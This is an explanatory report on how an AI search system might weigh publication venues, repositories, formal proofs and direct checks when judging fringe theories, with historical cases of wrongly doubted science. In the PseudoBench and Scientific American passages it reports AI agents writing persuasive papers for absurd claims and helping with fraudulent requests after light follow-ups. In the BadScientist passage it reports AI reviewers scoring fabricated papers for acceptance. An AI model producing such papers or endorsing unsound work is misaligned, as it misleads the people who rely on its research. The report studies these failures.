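In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access journals. The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its own graph showed the same effect at every dose. According to *Preserving the Open Access Benefits*, 157 journals (52%) accepted it, and only 36 (12%) produced reviews that recognised its flaws. Another 98 rejected it, and the rest had apparently closed or not reached a decision, so 62% of the journals that decided accepted it.

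Bohannon sent no sound paper for comparison, so the sting doesn't show how strongly a journal's acceptance indicates that a paper is sound. If the journals, which accepted his flawed paper 62% of the time, would accept 90% of sound papers, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.62, or about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. A stricter journal that accepted 30% of sound papers and 5% of flawed ones would give a ratio of 6, but it would also reject most sound papers.

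The sting had no control group of subscription journals, so it can't show that they would have done better. It used one kind of paper with obvious faults, and a journal that caught those might still miss subtler ones.

Other researchers seem to make little use of predatory articles. Björk, Kanto-Karvonen and Harviainen (2020) randomly sampled 250 articles published in predatory journals in 2014 and counted their citations over five years. The articles averaged 2.6 citations, and 56% had none. Articles in journals indexed by Scopus averaged 18.1 citations over the same period, and only 9% had none. But an article that no scientist has cited can still reach a language model, just as one from a predatory journal reached the cancer patient.

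### Lists, checklists and a machine-learning screen

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, kept the best-known list of suspected predatory journals and publishers from about 2008 to 2017. Bohannon's sting gives the list some support. Of the listed publishers that reached a decision, 82% accepted the fake paper, compared with 45% for publishers in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which lists journals that meet certain standards.

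Nearly one in five publishers on Beall's list rejected the paper, and almost half of the supposedly good publishers accepted it. Critics also objected that Beall's judgements were informal and hard to check, and some listed publishers threatened to sue. He closed the list in 2017, so it does not cover journals founded since then.

Cabells sells access to a list of predatory journals and a list of verified ones. Its staff and published criteria make it less dependent on one person's opinion, but a system without a subscription can't use it. Different lists also contradict one another. Grudniewicz and colleagues report that some journals in DOAJ appeared as predatory on Beall's list, Cabells' list or both. They add that outsiders can't tell whether a list's compilers left a journal out deliberately or never looked at it. A search system should therefore treat an unlisted journal as unknown.

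Selective indexes rarely remove journals they have accepted. *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus* found that, by June 2025, Scopus had stopped indexing 58 (0.66%) of the 8,730 journals that were in both DOAJ and Scopus. Nearly all the others may have deserved to stay, but Scopus may also be slow to remove journals that don't.

Checklists let readers judge a journal for themselves. Cukier and colleagues (2020) reviewed 93 of them, averaging 11 items each, and found only three that met their standard for being evidence-based. Almost none weighted their items, so a reader who ticked six of eleven boxes would usually have no way of knowing whether that was bad.

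In *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*, Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025) trained a classifier to identify questionable journals, using 12,869 journals that DOAJ had vetted and 2,536 that it had removed for breaking its quality rules. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* (2025), questionable journals tended to publish an unusually large number of articles, and their authors tended to have many affiliations and to cite themselves often.

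The team then ran the classifier on 15,191 open-access journals. Particle.news' *AI Screens Open-Access Journals, Flags 1,000+ as Questionable in Science Advances Study* reports that the classifier flagged 1,437, of which an estimated 345 were false alarms, and missed about 1,782 questionable journals. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these.

| | Questionable | Acceptable | Total |
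|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 | 1,437 |
| Not flagged | 1,782 | 11,972 | 13,754 |
| Total | 2,874 | 12,317 | 15,191 |

About 76% of the journals the screen flagged were questionable, so a flag is informative. But the screen caught only 38% of the questionable journals. A journal drawn at random had a 19% chance of being questionable, and one that passed the screen still had a 13% chance.

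Users can adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they will then miss more bad journals. Zhuang and colleagues recommend that experts review the results. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses that Acuna founded a company that develops such tools, which gives him a commercial interest in them.

### Honest journals that look predatory

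Many warning signs of a predatory journal are also signs of a small budget. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* found spelling errors on the home pages of 66% of suspected predatory journals, compared with 6% of presumed legitimate open-access ones. It also lists a very low publication fee as a warning sign. An honest journal in a poorer country may show both signs because its authors can't afford a higher fee and its editors write English as a second or third language.

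A journal's absence from indexes can also mislead. *Discriminating Between Legitimate and Predatory Open Access Journals* searched for journals in emergency medicine and found that 25 of 55 were in no recognised index, which it calls highly suspicious. Yet at least two of the 25 were legitimate, including a Japanese journal that had stopped publishing. New journals are also missing from DOAJ, because they must publish for at least a year before they can apply.

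Beall's views made some critics doubt that he treated publishers outside rich countries fairly. In a 2015 blog post, he compared SciELO, a respected network of mainly Latin American journals, to a favela. The machine-learning screen has a similar but milder problem, since it had trouble classifying some journals, including those of small scholarly societies with little online presence.

A fairer system would give more weight to false statements than to a lack of polish, because a fake impact factor is misleading whatever the publisher's budget, while a blurry logo proves very little. If a journal claims to be indexed, the system can check the index. It can also look for the listed editors on their universities' websites.

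### What an identifier certifies

Self-published frameworks often appear in open repositories, sites that store papers and give them permanent identifiers without peer review. The usual identifier is a DOI, a code that still leads to a document if its web address changes. A working DOI shows that someone deposited a file, but not that anyone else has read it or that its claims are true.

Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, says on its help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that to peer reviewers and expert communities.

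Identifiers can also make a body of work look larger than it is. Zenodo gives each version of a record its own DOI, plus one for all the versions together, so a paper revised twice has four. If all 40 documents on the invented Framework F were deposited there and each revised twice, a system that counted DOIs would find 160.

### How four repositories screen papers

Repositories differ in what they check before posting a paper, although none of the four in this table carries out peer review.

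| Repository | Who screens | What the screening covers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their field | Scholarly form, originality and interest to researchers |
| Preprints.org | Staff, with help from researchers and an advisory board | Basic scientific content, author background and ethics |
| Zenodo | Software and moderators without subject expertise | Spam and material unrelated to research |
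| viXra | Nobody, formally | The site refuses some submissions, such as libellous or plagiarised ones |

According to Preprints.org's page *How it works*, screening usually takes less than 24 hours, which leaves little time to evaluate an argument. Zenodo may hide uploads from search engines if it has not yet approved the user, according to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*. Whether a model retrieves a document can therefore depend on the uploader's account as well as on the text.

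A repository's name can be informative because of who chooses to use it. Philip Gibbs, an independent physicist, founded viXra in 2009 after hearing complaints about arXiv's moderation. He told Physics World (2009) that it was partly an experiment to see what wasn't getting into arXiv. A paper on viXra is thus more likely than one on arXiv to be one that arXiv's moderators rejected or that its author expected them to reject. But the moderators may have been wrong, and some authors use viXra for other reasons.

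### The flood of AI-written papers

In August 2025, preprint services told *Nature* that a relatively small proportion of their submissions showed signs of AI writing (infoDOCKET, *AI content is tainting preprints*, 2025). The pressure on arXiv grew quickly after that. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Not all of the growth is low-quality work, because authors also use AI for legitimate research.

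Gault (2026) lists the measures arXiv took within a year. In late 2025, it stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for careless use of AI.

The bans require what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that do not exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some suspended authors will have to get work, typically three papers, through peer review before arXiv lifts all restrictions. A lone theorist who checks every reference would not break this rule, even if the theory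 is weak.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, a cap it called a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but the rise suggests that much of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month.

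The cap limits how fast an author can post but doesn't restrict what they can claim. Framework F's author could still deposit all 40 documents in 20 months if the moderators accepted them. The cap also affects productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the rate at which science enters the record now depends on volunteers' time rather than on how much science people are doing.

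Preprints.org describes its response in *Preprints in the Age of AI*, published in April 2026 after press reports about the preprints on the invented disease bixonimania. It has checked authors in more detail since 2024, adopted rules on disclosing AI use, and involved its advisory board more in screening. It also asks AI developers to make their systems distinguish preprints from peer-reviewed articles.

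Zenodo permits AI as a tool but excludes AI-generated content that has no human research behind it. One warning sign in its guidance, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, is speculative claims "presented as established findings" without evidence, peer review or earlier publication in a recognised venue. A fringe framework can fit this description even if no AI helped write it. An untested prediction presented as a prediction would not fit it, so the wording of a claim matters as well as the support for it.

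The owner of viXra opened a separate archive for AI-assisted papers in March 2025. According to *preprint servers of AI generated papers*, the archive added a sister site in July that charges $19 per submission. Separate archives help a search system only if authors are honest about which one their paper belongs in.

The arXiv label can represent different checks in different years. An author's first arXiv paper from 2026 has an endorser, while one from 2024 may have needed only a university email address. The endorser vouches for the author's place in the field but does not review the results.

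### Retracted papers from good journals

Leading journals publish serious errors too. *Nature* published a paper claiming superconductivity near room temperature and later retracted it because it did not accurately describe its materials, measurements or data processing. According to 404 Media, another serious journal had to retract a paper with an absurd AI-generated picture of a rat. If a system starts by assuming that every peer-reviewed article is highly reliable and never checks for retractions, it will trust such papers as much as any others.

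Language models can't be relied on to recall that a paper has been retracted. The three offline models in Thelwall's test missed most high-profile retractions, and all three missed the same 125 of the 161 articles, so combining their answers would not have helped much. Their explanations often cited the absence of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that the answers were based on the supplied text instead of training.

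The models did much better with a visible label. Three other articles in the test had "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

Given only the titles and abstracts of articles that had not been retracted, the models wrongly claimed retraction 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06%. They identified 12% to 18% of the retracted articles. A claim of retraction is therefore a good reason to look the article up, although Thelwall concludes that such claims are safe to ignore. The answer "not retracted" is almost worthless, because the models also gave it for most retracted articles.

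The models also could not identify the faults in articles. When Thelwall asked whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. An informal check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases. A system that used these answers to discount articles would discount nearly all of them.

Looking up the retraction is simpler. A system can use the DOI to find the publisher's current page or search the Retraction Watch database, then add any notice to the text that the model reads.

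### A starting estimate

Sound work often appears first as a preprint. In physics and mathematics, arXiv has long been the main way of circulating papers before peer review, so excluding preprints would hide much current research in those fields. Leading journals have also rejected good papers.

A search system should use the place of publication to set its starting estimate of a paper's reliability, which the content and outside evidence can then change. A reviewer's approval substitutes for checks the system has not made. Once the system has found a replication of an experiment or an error in a proof, that evidence should count for more than the journal's name.

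Suppose all the documents of Framework F and Framework G, which is also invented, are on Zenodo. The system should start with the same low estimate for both frameworks and apply the label once to each framework, not once per document. Forty documents that passed the same spam check have not passed scientific review. If F's author then published one paper in a journal that accepts most submissions, the estimate for F should hardly change.

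For G, the more important venue is the one that published the independent laboratory's measurement. If it was a predatory journal, the system should confirm that the laboratory exists and that its researchers stand behind the paper. If it was a repository, the lack of peer review is a reason to look closely at the method, but the measurement still gives G evidence that F lacks.

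## Testing the claims themselves

Citations and publication venues show who else has looked at a theory. A model can also test parts of the theory directly, using its text, arithmetic and published data. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. They add some details to Framework F and Framework G. The frameworks and the added details are all invented.

### Definitions and units

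To check a coined term, a model can look up its definition, then every unfamiliar word in that definition, and so on. The chain should end in words that other people use or in a way to measure something. Suppose F defines sorvic drag as the loss of "helic tension", and helic tension as whatever sorvic drag uses up. Nobody could use these definitions to tell whether a particular disc was losing helic tension. G also coins a term, but one of its documents explains how to measure the quantity with a standard laboratory instrument.

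Circular definitions are sometimes acceptable. Force and mass are hard to define without each other, but physicists can measure both with springs and balances. A term may also seem circular because the system missed the document that defines it. If only one of F's 40 documents contains a proper definition, a random selection of five would leave it out seven times in eight, so the system should search for a definition before calling the term circular.

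Equations have to balance in their units. Suppose F gives the braking torque on a disc as

T = s m ω

where s is a pure number, m is the disc's mass and ω is its rate of rotation. Torque has units of kg·m²/s², but the right-hand side has units of kg/s, so the equation is wrong as written. The author could repair it by giving s units of m²/s, but this turns s into a constant that somebody has to measure. Passing the check means little, because any multiple of m r² ω², where r is the radius, has the units of torque. Failing it can also be innocent, since particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1 and leave it out of their equations.

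Simple arithmetic can also expose errors in data. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. Another tool, statcheck, tests whether p-values match the statistics reported with them. Ordinary software does both calculations, so persuasive writing can't affect the result. But sound papers also contain such errors, and a wrong average doesn't refute a theory.

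### Known results and new predictions

A new theory has to agree with existing measurements. Einstein's formula for kinetic energy, for example, reduces to the older ½mv² at low speeds.

Suppose F claims that sorvic drag removes a millionth of any rotating body's speed every hour. The Earth would then lose about 0.9% of its rotation in a year, and the day would grow by about 13 minutes. Ancient eclipse records show that the day lengthens by about two thousandths of a second per century. This check needs only a reference work and a line of arithmetic, and it can refute a claim even if no critic has mentioned it.

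Suppose a framework, G, agrees with the standard theory except at very low temperatures, where nobody has taken measurements. G fits the existing measurements, but so would many false theories that agree with the standard one under ordinary conditions.

A model should therefore also check whether the theory predicts anything that its rivals do not. Once F's author added that nearby instruments suppress sorvic drag, F and ordinary mechanics predicted the same reading for every disc in a laboratory, so no such reading can favour F. G predicted a low-temperature effect that the standard theory ruled out, so the laboratory's measurement was informative. Some valuable work, such as a simpler explanation of existing results, makes no new predictions.

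Repositories that keep dated versions make it easy to check whether an author made a prediction before anyone knew the result. If G's predicted value appeared a year before the measurement and never changed, the author could not have fitted it to the data. If the sorvic constant changed after each new experiment, F's agreement with those experiments would be weak evidence for F.

Vowels and Cummins built Kurate, a system that checks papers in several ways, including comparing them with any plans the researchers registered before a trial. They ran it on 4,347 medical papers, most of them reports of randomised trials, and it excluded 2,287 (53%) from use as supporting evidence. The most common problems were low statistical power, selective reporting and analyses that the researchers had not specified in advance.

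The software made these exclusions, and it was compared with human experts only on how well it extracted information. It matched the experts on 294 of 370 items from published results. But even if many of the exclusions were mistaken, a system that required every paper to have a complete advance plan would reject a good deal of mainstream medicine along with F.

Reproducing a result takes more work than any other check. A model can rerun published code or repeat a calculation, but for a laboratory measurement it has to find a report from someone who has repeated it. It should search using the field's ordinary terms as well as the author's. G has one such repeat measurement and F has none, but that doesn't mean anyone tried to repeat F's and failed.

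### Why no single check is enough

In 1983, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that no set of conditions applies to all sciences and to nothing else. The checks above have the same problem. A theorem needs no experiment, a geologist can't rerun an ice age, and astrologers make testable predictions. Laudan concluded that philosophers should stop looking for a definition of pseudoscience and ask how well the evidence supports each claim.

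Massimo Pigliucci replied in 2013 that many useful concepts have no strict definition. He treats science as a group of activities that share overlapping features and differ in how strong their theory and evidence are. Boudry, who edited a book on pseudoscience with Pigliucci, separates two questions that Laudan had combined. The first is how to distinguish serious inquiry from work that only imitates it, which Boudry considers the important question. The second is how to distinguish science from other serious inquiry, such as history. He thinks this boundary is vague but matters little.

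A search system can avoid most of this argument by reporting which checks a claim passes and which it fails. Several failures are usually more informative than one, but they may have a single cause. If F includes no method for measuring sorvic drag, its proponents will also have trouble making a precise prediction or getting anyone to reproduce a result.

### What a proof checker can settle

Some mathematical claims are short enough to check directly. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials. It held that such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks small volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Anthropic's Fable model:

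M(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but M(1, −1, 5) and M(0, 2, −16) both equal (0, 2, 0), so M has no inverse. A reader can confirm the determinant with algebra software and check the two points by hand. The claim first appeared on social media, but that didn't matter. Several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

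Longer arguments need a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language and proof checker designed for this, and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

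But Lean checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the mistake is easy to miss. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

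The same mismatch can occur when the proof is valid. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main result, so a search system that assumed Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would be introducing the error itself.

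Comparing the two statements can take an expert a long time. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

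A system also has to run the code instead of trusting a claim that it works. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a file can compile with gaps. Lean's checker can also have bugs. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The disproof contained no "sorry" but exploited a bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. Such bugs are a reason to use an up-to-date checker, but a mismatch between the code and the prose is more common.

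A formal proof in a theory about the physical world can show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. F's author could write "sorvic drag slows every rotating body" as an axiom and correctly prove that sorvic drag slows the Earth. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and the model should read that list before reporting that Lean has verified F.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

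The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a and b that share no prime factor, and their sum c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r = 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than 0, c exceeds r^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, an eminent number theorist at Kyoto University, claimed to have proved the abc conjecture using his inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which has its own terms, such as "Hodge theaters" and "log-theta-lattices". But IUT is not a self-referential fringe framework, because independent specialists have studied the proof and identified the step they dispute.

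Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, outlines the idea. An elliptic curve, a kind of curve important in number theory, has a size called its height, h. The theory is supposed to show that h equals N times h, for a large number N, up to a small error E. In simplified form:

Nh ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E / (N − 1)

This limits the height, which leads to the abc conjecture. The argument depends on E being small. If E had to be as large as (N − 1)h, the inequality would reduce to h ≤ h, which does not limit the height.

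Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix concluded that "there is no proof" and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. They located the problem at Corollary 3.12 of the third IUT paper, where Mochizuki compares the two sizes. In their view, making the comparison consistent requires a rescaling so large that the inequality becomes useless.

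Mochizuki replied that this happens only within a single system of addition and multiplication, whereas his argument relates two. He describes the logic as "rather simple" and blames the dispute mainly on miscommunication.

The proof passed peer review, but Mochizuki was chief editor of the journal that accepted it in 2020. Peter Woit's *Latest on abc* calls it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintain that it is flawed. Scholze said at the time that his judgement had not changed. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by a mathematician who visited Mochizuki several times and eventually agreed with Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms.

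In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi agrees that the proof needs many different versions of a certain structure and that Mochizuki had not clearly shown they exist. But he thinks Scholze and Stix were wrong to argue that these versions cannot exist.

Formal proof could settle whether the argument works, but nobody has completed one. In April 2026, Mochizuki described his group's Lean code as "skeletal" and placed it early in the first of five stages. Project LANA, a separate attempt to verify IUT by computer, published a report in July. According to passages quoted in the comments on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), the project agrees with Scholze and Stix that the comparison they describe fails, but does not think Mochizuki's argument uses it. The project says the argument depends instead on a different condition, which is "not manifestly false"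 but which the project cannot prove.

Woit, who says he is not an expert on this, concludes that the report found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one. Project LANA (2026) is more cautious and does not yet take a position on whether IUT proves the conjecture. On either reading, outsiders have not been able to verify a proof of the essential step.

On 7 December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working extensively with Anthropic's Claude, had proved the abc conjecture. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had so far released only formal statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of every proof. If Lean accepts the completed proof, the conjecture is true, but that would not repair Mochizuki's argument. A search system should therefore treat "Is the abc conjecture true?" and "Did Mochizuki prove it?" as separate questions.

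### What PseudoBench measures

*PseudoBench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents resist pseudoscience. Its researchers collected claims from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum, selected 200 of the most absurd, and paired each with supposed evidence. Seven agents then had to carry out a research project on each claim and write it up as a paper. An AI judge scored the papers from 0 to 100 for quality, alignment with the claim, and persuasiveness:

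resistance = 100 − (quality + alignment + persuasiveness) / 3

The best agent scored 27.4% and the worst 15.4%. The agents openly refused at most 4% of the tasks and took between 3.5 and 14 minutes on average to write a paper. At that speed, one agent could write 40 papers like Framework F's in two to ten hours, so the size of a collection is no longer good evidence of its author's effort. One agent's citation pattern was similar to F's, with 78% of its references pointing to its own material.

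The resistance score is a poor guide to what the models believe. The agents had instructions to favour material that supported the claim and not to turn the task into "an external truth-checking exercise". Good writing also lowers the resistance score. A polished paper that completely rejected its claim could score 100 for quality and 0 for the other two measures, giving a resistance of only 67%.

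The researchers then tested OpenAI's Codex agent with a neutral prompt that left out those instructions. The share of papers that rejected or replaced the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%, and average persuasiveness fell from 74 to 20. The original scores therefore measure compliance more than belief. The researchers count the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, but some of these papers weakened the claim without abandoning it.

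The type of claim also mattered. The judge's average score for how well a paper preserved its original claim was 74 to 75 for mathematics and mysticism, but 86 to 87 for physics, engineering and earth science. The researchers suggest that mathematics scored lower because agents can check it by calculation, and mysticism because it doesn't sound like science. A false physical theory uses familiar formulas and models but is often hard to refute quickly. F has the same combination, so it may be harder for a model to reject than an openly mystical theory.

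PseudoBench deliberately leaves out frontier hypotheses and genuine scientific controversies. An agent that rejected every unusual idea would do well on it, so the scores don't measure how these agents would treat G.

### Reviewers that miss unsound work

Asking a model to review a paper removes the pressure to support it, but the review may still be wrong. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had an AI agent write papers without real experiments, then submitted them to AI reviewers. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A search system that kept only the score would lose those concerns.

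AI reviewers can also be too harsh, as when Gemma 3 reported errors in nearly every article in Thelwall's test. Asking them for the exact equation or sentence at fault would help, because a person or another program could then check it.

Human reviewers miss errors too. Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* discusses an article in Physics Letters B that developed an idea from OpenAI's GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined the article after publication and concluded that the idea was incorrect. One commenter on the post thought "nonsense" was too harsh a word, while another defended the word, arguing that the article's criteria tested something other than what it claimed to show. Oppenheim warned that more papers will pass peer review because they look technically correct.

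### When a chatbot endorses a theory

Some amateur theories now develop in long conversations with a chatbot. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests ranging from amateurs' sincere questions to outright fraud. In one request, a user with spare-time ideas about gravity asked where to post them. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. But after simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some requests.

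The results call for some caution because "help" included giving information that a user could act on, and another language model judged the answers. Claude models were the most resistant, but one of the two people behind the project works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He did the project in a personal capacity.

eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers advice to people whose chatbot has endorsed their theory. Its warning signs include a long conversation, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, new terminology, and words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "coherence". Most of these signs describe how a theory arose or what it sounds like, and G's coined term would match one of them. The post itself says that an AI's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

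It first recommends giving the theory to a different model with no memory of the conversation, without saying whose theory it is. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The author should then turn the theory into a specific numerical prediction, publish the prediction and the planned analysis, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. The author should wait until after the experiment to write a short account and ask scientists for comments.

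One commenter objected that much real science has no new hypothesis or experiment. The commenter would ask instead whether the author knows the current state of the field and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that people with unsound theories would use any exception to excuse themselves from testing.

A search system can apply the first step by sending each important claim to a separate model that has not seen the user's conversation. Pradhan and Goley's results support this, since Claude Opus 4.5 spotted impossible statistics far more often when it reviewed a claim alone. The request needs careful wording. The post's suggested prompt mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research, which could make the model harsher, and the post gives no figures for how often the prompt leads a model to reject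 sound work.

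## Sound work that such filters would reject

A filter strict enough to reject the invented Framework F will also reject some correct work. Defenders of unorthodox theories usually make this point with famous examples. The details of those examples matter because some signals would have worked well on them and others badly.

### Continental drift

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later moved apart. Most of his evidence came from other people's work. The edges of Africa and South America fit together, the same fossil reptile occurs in both, and ancient glaciers left scratches on rocks in India and southern Africa.

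Wegener's book on continental drift went through four editions and several translations, and American petroleum geologists held a symposium on drift in 1926. Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain supported the idea. This history contradicts the popular story that geologists laughed at an outsider and ignored him for half a century.

The critics also had good objections. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that overstated the speed of Greenland's westward drift by a factor of hundreds. The historian Naomi Oreskes argued in 1999 that American geologists rejected drift mainly because it conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology. She thought the missing mechanism mattered less, since they had accepted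 ice ages without agreeing on a cause.

Geologists came to accept continental drift because of new data. In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks indicated that the continents had moved relative to one another. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor records reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as it spreads away from a ridge, which should leave matching magnetic stripes on both sides. Ship surveys had found such stripes by 1966. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper.

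Wegener was right that the continents moved but wrong about the forces that moved them. A model checking his physics in 1926 should therefore have judged the two claims separately and rejected only the second.

### Heegner's proof

Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Some number systems that include the square root of a negative number lack this property. In the system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). By 1934, mathematicians knew of nine systems of this type that have unique factorisation, and had proved that there could be at most one more. In 1952, Kurt Heegner, who had worked in radio engineering and held no university post, published a proof that there was no tenth.

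Specialists thought Heegner's argument depended on a result in an old textbook by Heinrich Weber that nobody had properly proved. Heegner died in 1965, before they changed their minds. Alan Baker and Harold Stark published accepted proofs in 1966 and 1967. Stark went back to Heegner's paper and reported in 1969 that the gap was small and easy to fill.

*Mathematische Zeitschrift*, a leading journal, had published Heegner's proof, though people sometimes tell this as the story of an amateur whom the profession shut out. But Heegner lacked a reader willing to work through a difficult paper and find out how serious the gap was. A formal proof could have settled that question, but no proof checkers existed in 1952.

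### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in stomach tissue samples in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a physician in training, then examined 100 patients and reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that all 13 with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria. Most doctors at the time blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and Australia's gastroenterology society had rejected Marshall's conference abstract in 1983.

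Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He never had an ulcer, although the best-known version of the story is that he gave himself one and proved his critics wrong. His experiment supported a link between the bacteria and inflammation, but in only one person.

Doubt was reasonable in 1984, because many people carry the bacteria without getting an ulcer. Other laboratories soon found the same bacteria, but the decisive evidence came from treatment trials. An Austrian team reported in 1993 that ulcers returned within a year in 86% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, compared with 8% of those who also took antibiotics. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the medical profession had accepted the theory about as fast as the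 evidence allowed.

### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public it was a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. There was already some evidence against this. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, one singer had probably infected 52 of the 60 others, which is hard to explain by touch and large droplets alone.

In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. Within days, the WHO accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In 2021, it changed its public advice to say that people can catch the virus from particles that stay in the air. By then, researchers had studied more outbreaks and recovered live virus from the air of a hospital room. Others had found that part of the resistance came from an old mistake in medical guidance,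 which assumed that particles larger than 5 micrometres fall quickly, although much larger ones can float across a room.

Two groups of experts disagreed, and the official body had sided with one of them. Many of the scientists who signed the letter were aerosol specialists with university posts and long publication records, so the outcome was not a victory of outsiders over experts.

### Which signals would have failed

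The table applies the signals to the evidence available before each dispute ended.

| Case | Signals against it | Signals in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Author trained in another field; impossible mechanism; opposition from most American geologists | Evidence collected by other people; independent supporters in several countries |
| Heegner's proof | No university post; specialists' doubts; no outside confirmation | Leading journal; an argument that anyone with the training could check |
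| Bacteria and ulcers | Prevailing medical opinion; rejected abstract | Leading journal; the same bacteria found by other laboratories |
| Airborne COVID-19 | Denial by the WHO | Many independent authors; peer-reviewed papers; data from outbreaks |

Majority or official opinion was wrong in all four cases. Wegener and Heegner's lack of credentials in the field counted against them, and may also have made experts less willing to read their arguments carefully. A system that gave full weight to both opinion and credentials could therefore count some of the same doubt twice.

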